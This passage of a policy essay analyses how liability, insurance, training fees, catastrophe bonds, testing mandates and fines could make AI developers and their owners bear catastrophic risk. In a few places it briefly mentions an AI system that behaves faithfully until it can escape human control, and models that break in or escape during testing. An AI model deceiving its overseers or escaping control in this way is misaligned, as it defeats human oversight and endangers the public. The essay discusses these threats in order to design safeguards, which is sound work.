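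The nearest example is the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, but that decision did not last. One lasting decision of this kind would be stronger evidence about a board's power than several years without one. Suppose a board with real power would make such a decision in 20% of years, and a board without real power in 1%. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely would be 95% confident that the board had real power after seeing one such decision. Three years without one would lower her confidence only to about 35%, because even a powerful board would seldom need to act. Managers who expect a veto may also drop a risky plan before it reaches the board, and outsiders would never hear about it.

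## Liability and insurance rules that return losses to owners

Trusts and nonprofit boards change who makes decisions at an AI company, but its shareholders can still lose no more than they invested. Liability and insurance rules could change shareholders' payoffs by making them pay for more of the harm after an accident or by charging them for the risk in advance.

### Shareholder liability beyond the investment

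The most direct reform would end limited liability towards accident victims. In 1991, Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, argued that shareholders should owe a company's unpaid damages in proportion to the shares they hold. Lenders and suppliers, who can bargain, would still have no claim on them. If *H* is the harm and *A* the amount victims can recover from the company, someone who owns a fraction *s* of the shares would owe

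*s* × max(*H* − *A*, 0)

If Anthropic caused a $10 trillion accident and its victims recovered all $248 billion of its cash, shareholders under a proportional liability rule would still owe about $8,900 for each $1,000 of stock, valued at the offer price. Easterbrook and Fischel warned that shareholders with unlimited liability would need to monitor one another's wealth. A proportional rule avoids this because no shareholder owes more when another cannot pay.

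But Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledged that personal bankruptcy would still limit what shareholders pay. Anthropic's founders would together owe about $1.2 trillion, and if most of their wealth was in Anthropic, they would have little left to pay it with. Amazon would owe $1.4 trillion and could pay far more of it, but its Anthropic shares carry no votes. The rule would therefore change incentives least for the people who control the company. It could still restrain them indirectly, since rich investors would refuse to fund a developer they thought reckless.

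Collecting the money would also be hard. LoPucki objects in *Against Limited Liability* that victims would need thousands of lawsuits to collect from so many shareholders. Other critics doubted that courts could enforce such debts across state and national borders, or track shares that change hands every day. A company might also pay out its money and dissolve before a slow-acting harm was discovered. State law commonly lets victims pursue former shareholders for only three to five years after the company dissolves.

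LoPucki would instead impose liability on whoever controlled the company when the wrongful act occurred, even if they owned no shares. Victims could then usually bring a single lawsuit. At Anthropic they would probably sue the founders and might also sue the trustees, who elect most of the board. A trustee who could lose her savings and gain nothing from the company's success would be very cautious, but few people would take the job on those terms.

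The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, such as those that kill at least 100 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. Victims would no longer have to prove negligence. The bill would also cover any parent company with day-to-day authority over a developer's models, so SpaceX could not avoid liability by putting xAI in a subsidiary that SpaceX's managers ran. Passive investors would not be liable. If the harm exceeded everything the developer and its parent owned, their shareholders would lose no more than they do now.

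### Damages for near misses

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, proposes charging companies for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system caused a small accident that revealed a much larger danger, courts would add punitive damages to the ordinary compensation. If *q* is the yearly chance of such a near miss and *p* the yearly chance of a catastrophe too large to collect for, a simple formula for the extra damages is

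*P* = *pH* / *q*

The company would then pay an average of *pH* a year, the average yearly harm from the catastrophe. The table is based on a 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe.

| Yearly chance of a near miss | Punitive damages for each one |
|---|---|
| 20% | $50 billion |
| 5% | $200 billion |
| 1% | $1,000 billion |
| 0.2% | $5,000 billion |

A company with $1 trillion could pay in the first three cases but not the fourth. In general, near misses must be at least *H*/*A* times as common as catastrophes, or the punitive damages will be too large to collect. Weil accepts that his proposal fails for dangers that give no warning. The worst dangers may give none, according to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, because a system that understood its situation might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control.

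Developers could also reduce their liability without making a catastrophe less likely. In the first row, a company that halved its near misses this way would save $5 billion a year until the courts noticed. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, argues that courts should give heavy weight to whether preventing the small accident would also have reduced the large risk. Concealment may be a bigger problem. Two of the three victims of Anthropic's July 2026 break-ins learned of them only from the company, and a possible $50 billion bill would give a developer a strong reason to hide an incident.

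American courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have never based them on harm that didn't occur, so the change would probably need legislation. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) adds that it might violate the constitutional right to due process, and that juries' estimates would vary so much that developers might prefer to spend money on lawyers. Chen and Hua are more favourable, because in their model damages above the actual harm can discourage companies from giving AI too much autonomy. But when research can be aimed specifically at extreme risks, no liability rule in the model is fully efficient, and direct regulation can do better.

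### Compulsory insurance

An insurance requirement replaces an uncertain future loss with a premium the company must pay now. If the premium reflects the company's precautions, owners save money by being careful, even if they could never have paid the damages themselves.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a liability scheme for AI based on the rules for American nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic AI accidents, and nobody else could be sued for them. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to carry insurance. Making one party liable keeps several insurers from having to cover the same accident, and the cap keeps premiums affordable. Trout thinks a cap much above $200 billion would lead developers to cut back their activity rather than take more care.

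At today's valuations, a $200 billion ceiling on damages could protect owners more than it protects the public. Trout wanted the ceiling to be well above what a developer could pay, but Anthropic's cash alone now exceeds it. If an accident would wipe out the company, the $5 billion safeguard from the earlier examples is worth about $5.5 billion a year to Anthropic's shareholders. If the law capped damages at $200 billion and insurance paid them, the company might survive, and the safeguard would save only $1 billion a year in premiums, so shareholders would stop buying it.

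The insurer's power to inspect a company or refuse to cover it would therefore have to matter more than premiums. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* suggests requiring more cover as models become more dangerous, so a developer could not train one until an insurer agreed to cover it. Nuclear insurers send specialist engineers to inspect plants. After Three Mile Island, plant owners set up an institute that once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by showing the board and the regulator warnings he had ignored. In his later work, Trout, whose employer underwrites AI risks, recommends a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by the developers. He would bar developers from meeting the insurance requirement through pure captives, which are insurers owned by a single developer.

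Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect AI insurance to resemble cyber insurance, which they think has done little to make companies more secure. Cyber insurers lacked data because most victims kept attacks secret. They relied on questionnaires, partly because customers would leave for a competitor that asked fewer questions. Most premiums depended on a customer's revenue or industry, so better security earned little or no discount. Insurers also brought in lawyers who kept details of incidents out of the record, which reduced damages without making incidents less likely.

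A mandatory mutual insurer would remove the competition that kept cyber insurers from questioning applicants rigorously, and it would have only a few developers to inspect. It would still need to distinguish safe developers from unsafe ones. METR had access to unpublished evidence and was still not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. An insurer's engineers would probably face the same difficulty.

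### A fee before training

For risks too large for any insurer, Trout proposes that developers pay the government a fee before each large training run. The fee would equal the expected harm, so a developer would need enough money to cover only that amount, not the full damage from a disaster. If experts put the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 0.2%, the fee would be $20 billion. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the developer $10 billion, so it would have reason to spend $5 billion on one.

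The government would estimate *p* by surveying experts, including the developers. It would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays respondents more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty if most other respondents are honest. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so the government could exclude each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

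American nuclear plants paid for government cover according to their maximum power output, so an operator could not lower its fee by running its plant more carefully. An AI fee based only on computing power would have the same flaw.

Trout would spend the money on safety research, which developers tend to underfund because rivals can copy the results. The government would match developers' donations to research projects by a formula that favours projects with many backers. A project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million in total, but one that received $4 million from a single developer would get no match.

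### Making developers answer for one another

State insurance funds in the United States make surviving insurers cover the obligations of those that fail. Friedman (2025) proposes applying this idea to AI in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other developers would owe the rest, in shares that reflected how risky each was.

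In a hypothetical industry, five developers have $400 billion each, and one has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $2 trillion accident. A $5 billion safeguard would halve that chance. It would cut that developer's own expected losses by only $2 billion a year, so the developer would turn it down. If the other four had to cover the $1.6 trillion that developer couldn't pay, the safeguard would also cut their expected losses by $8 billion a year, and they would have good reason to demand it or help pay for it. Friedman expects developers to respond by sharing safety tools and auditing one another, and suggests exempting this cooperation from competition law.

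One proposal would normally require the responsible company to run out of money before its rivals had to cover the remaining losses, which keeps it from relying on them to pay. The formula for dividing those losses is less convincing because it would base each developer's share on computing power, model size and revenue. A developer could therefore lower its share by staying small, but would get no reduction for being careful.

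Friedman's proposal could speed up the race between developers, which he also hopes to slow. In one of the examples based on Tan's model, a developer held back because an accident would cost the company responsible $1,000 billion and its rival only $100 billion. If shared liability raised the rival's loss above $300 billion, a developer that was sure its competitor would deploy anyway would do better to deploy first, because waiting would spare it less of the loss. The proposal therefore works only if developers can stop one another, which is unlikely when some competitors are abroad.

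The industry's wealth also limits how much of a loss these rules can return to owners. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were together worth about $4.1 trillion in late 2026, so their entire value would cover less than half of the losses from a $10 trillion accident.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly return. After a disaster of a kind defined in advance, the investors would lose their money and it would go towards the damages, so victims could collect even if the developer went bankrupt.

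AI Frontiers assumes that investors in catastrophe bonds would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand a return of 10% to 14% because the risk is so uncertain. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most 0.005% of a $10 trillion loss. The market might grow to $5 billion within years, but that would still be small compared with such a loss.

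Developers with worse scores on an independent safety index would pay more, to encourage care. But even doubling a $10 million payment would not persuade a company to buy a $5 billion safeguard. The bonds might be more useful as a source of information, because their price would reflect how likely investors thought a disaster was. The signal would be noisy, though, because a high price might instead reflect investors' dislike of a bond that fails just as their technology shares are falling.

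If investors paid only after a court ruling, victims could wait years. Tying payment to a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of resources, would release the money sooner, but the event might occur without causing any real harm.

### Testing combined with liability

Testing can make liability work better even when a company can't pay for the worst outcome. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that can try a system on a small group before selling it to everyone. In the model, the developer is liable for the harm it causes, up to the amount of its revenue.

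Suppose a model would earn $100 billion, which is also its value to users. It has a 90% chance of doing $20 billion of harm and a 10% chance of doing $1,000 billion. A small trial costs almost nothing and reveals which amount of harm it would do. The table shows average results in billions of dollars.

| | Release untested | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 118 | 18 |
| Damages the developer pays | 28 | 18 |
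| Developer's profit | 72 | 72 |
| Net benefit to society | −18 | 72 |

A developer that released its model after a bad test result would owe its entire revenue in damages, so it has no reason to release the model, and limited liability does no harm in this case. But the developer earns $72 billion whether or not it tests, so any delay from testing would lead it to skip the test. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore concluded that mandatory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome.

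Their result depended on tests that reveal the harm completely. In a revised version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) allow for tests that leave some doubt and for developers who are more optimistic than the rest of society. Suppose a model passes its test but still has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm and a 99% chance of doing $20 billion. The average harm is about $120 billion, more than the model is worth. The developer expects to pay only $21 billion in damages, so it releases the model. An optimistic developer would expect to pay even less.

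The revised paper recommends that a regulator require the test and then decide whether to allow the release. In the model, this works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. A tax on expected harm, like Trout's fee, does less well because the right tax depends on the developer's private beliefs, which developers would misreport to pay less.

The case for approval depends on two assumptions that may not hold for the most dangerous systems. The first is that outcomes should be judged by the regulator's beliefs, but a regulator who is wrong or too close to the industry would approve the wrong systems. The second is that harm grows with the number of users, which would make a small trial fairly safe. But the July 2026 break-ins happened during tests, so even a small trial can do harm.

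### Lawsuits or regulation

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, would choose regulation over lawsuits if they had to pick one. Besides companies' limited assets and overconfidence, they point out that victims may be unable to prove that a particular model harmed them and that cases can take years. Fear of lawsuits may even discourage a developer from looking for dangers, since its own records could help victims prove negligence.

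They still want lawsuits as a supplement, because courts can act where rules are out of date and are harder for an industry to capture than a single agency. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would instead make liability the main tool, because he thinks it deals most directly with the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on others. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could backfire if it raised the public's own insurance costs by more than the added safety was worth.

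For harms larger than a company's assets, regulation has an advantage whichever side is right about courts. A regulator can punish a missing safeguard before any accident, so the expected penalty only has to exceed what the company saves by omitting it, even if the potential harm is much larger. If inspectors would catch a developer half the time, a fine of more than $10 billion would make it buy the $5 billion safeguard.

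### Fines and liability in late 2026

Current American fines are far smaller than that. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, it caps penalties at $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that focused more on liability. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

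The table applies these limits to Anthropic, assuming a yearly turnover of $81 billion, Parekh's estimate of its annualised revenue.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of Anthropic's $1.1 trillion value | Share of a $5 billion safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| EU AI Act | $2.4 billion | 0.2% | 49% |

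Anthropic would earn $1 million in about six and a half minutes. This comparison makes the state laws look slightly weaker than they are, because they mainly require disclosure, which costs far less than a major safeguard. But if reporting an incident would lower Anthropic's share price by 0.1%, not reporting it would save its shareholders $1.1 billion. The fines would be an even smaller share of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion value.

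These penalties are owed to governments, and victims can still sue for damages. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so people injured by a defective AI system don't have to prove negligence. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Neither the directive nor American negligence law makes shareholders cover damages that a bankrupt developer can't pay.

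Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits could make other tools more effective, because insurers, courts and investors need reliable evidence about safety. Schwarcz and Wolff favour mandatory reporting for the same reason.

Some legislators want to reduce developers' liability. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors in professional work if they published information about their models. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such shields remove the incentive to do more than the rules require. That incentive is worth preserving for a developer with a trillion dollars to lose.

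The United States has not adopted the approval system that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the section of Executive Order 14409 on new AI models authorises no mandatory licensing or clearance before release. The government has still intervened in individual cases, as when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, but developers can't plan around such decisions.

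### Pay and promises

Companies could change insiders' payoffs by contract without waiting for new laws. A board could pay managers a bonus for meeting safety targets, but it would have to be very large to influence Anthropic's founders. A plan that raised the company's value by 3.5% would earn each of them about $700 million, so a $100 million safety bonus would not outweigh it. Such a bonus could matter more to a hired manager. A poorly chosen target would do damage, because someone paid for a low number of reported incidents may report fewer instead of preventing them.

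Deferred pay makes managers wait for their money and lose it if something goes wrong. Suppose a manager earns $100 million for releasing a model that then has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster. If the company held the money for ten years, she would have a 9.6% chance of losing it, so she would still expect to keep more than $90 million. Deferral deters common failures much better than rare ones. It would deter her more if she also lost the money after a failed audit or a serious near miss.

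Under a mission bond, a developer would deposit money with an independent party and lose it if it broke a promise, such as a pledge to pause at a certain danger level. In the earlier example, skipping safety tests gained the owners $9 billion on average. A $20 billion bond would offset that gain if arbitrators had at least a 45% chance of enforcing it. Anthropic could afford the deposit, which would be about 8% of its cash.

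A bond would have made it expensive for the leading developers to weaken their pledges to pause. It might also have held them to pledges that achieved little while rivals continued development. Developers could avoid this problem by posting bonds together, with each one's promise conditional on the others'. The penalty could also be a loss of power instead of money. Anthropic's founders could agree that their special voting share would pass to the trust if the company broke its pledge. This penalty would fall on the people who made the decision and would cost shareholders nothing directly.

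### Reaching extinction risk

Nobody can collect damages after extinction, so unlimited shareholder liability, shared liability and catastrophe bonds can't directly deter companies from risking it. Fees before training, damages for near misses, mission bonds and regulatory approval could address extinction risk because they take effect beforehand.

The right fee would be very difficult to set. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $1 million, a training run with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction should carry a fee of $800 billion, which is more than three times Anthropic's cash and would in effect ban the run. At 1 in a million, the fee would be $8 billion, which Anthropic could pay. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by far more than a factor of 100, so whether the training went ahead would depend largely on whose estimate was used. A regulator deciding whether to approve the run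 would face the same uncertainty, but would not have to express it as a price.

Approval before public release would come too late if a model could escape or do serious damage while its developer was still testing it or using it internally. A rule meant to prevent extinction would therefore have to apply before training or internal use, as Trout's fee does.
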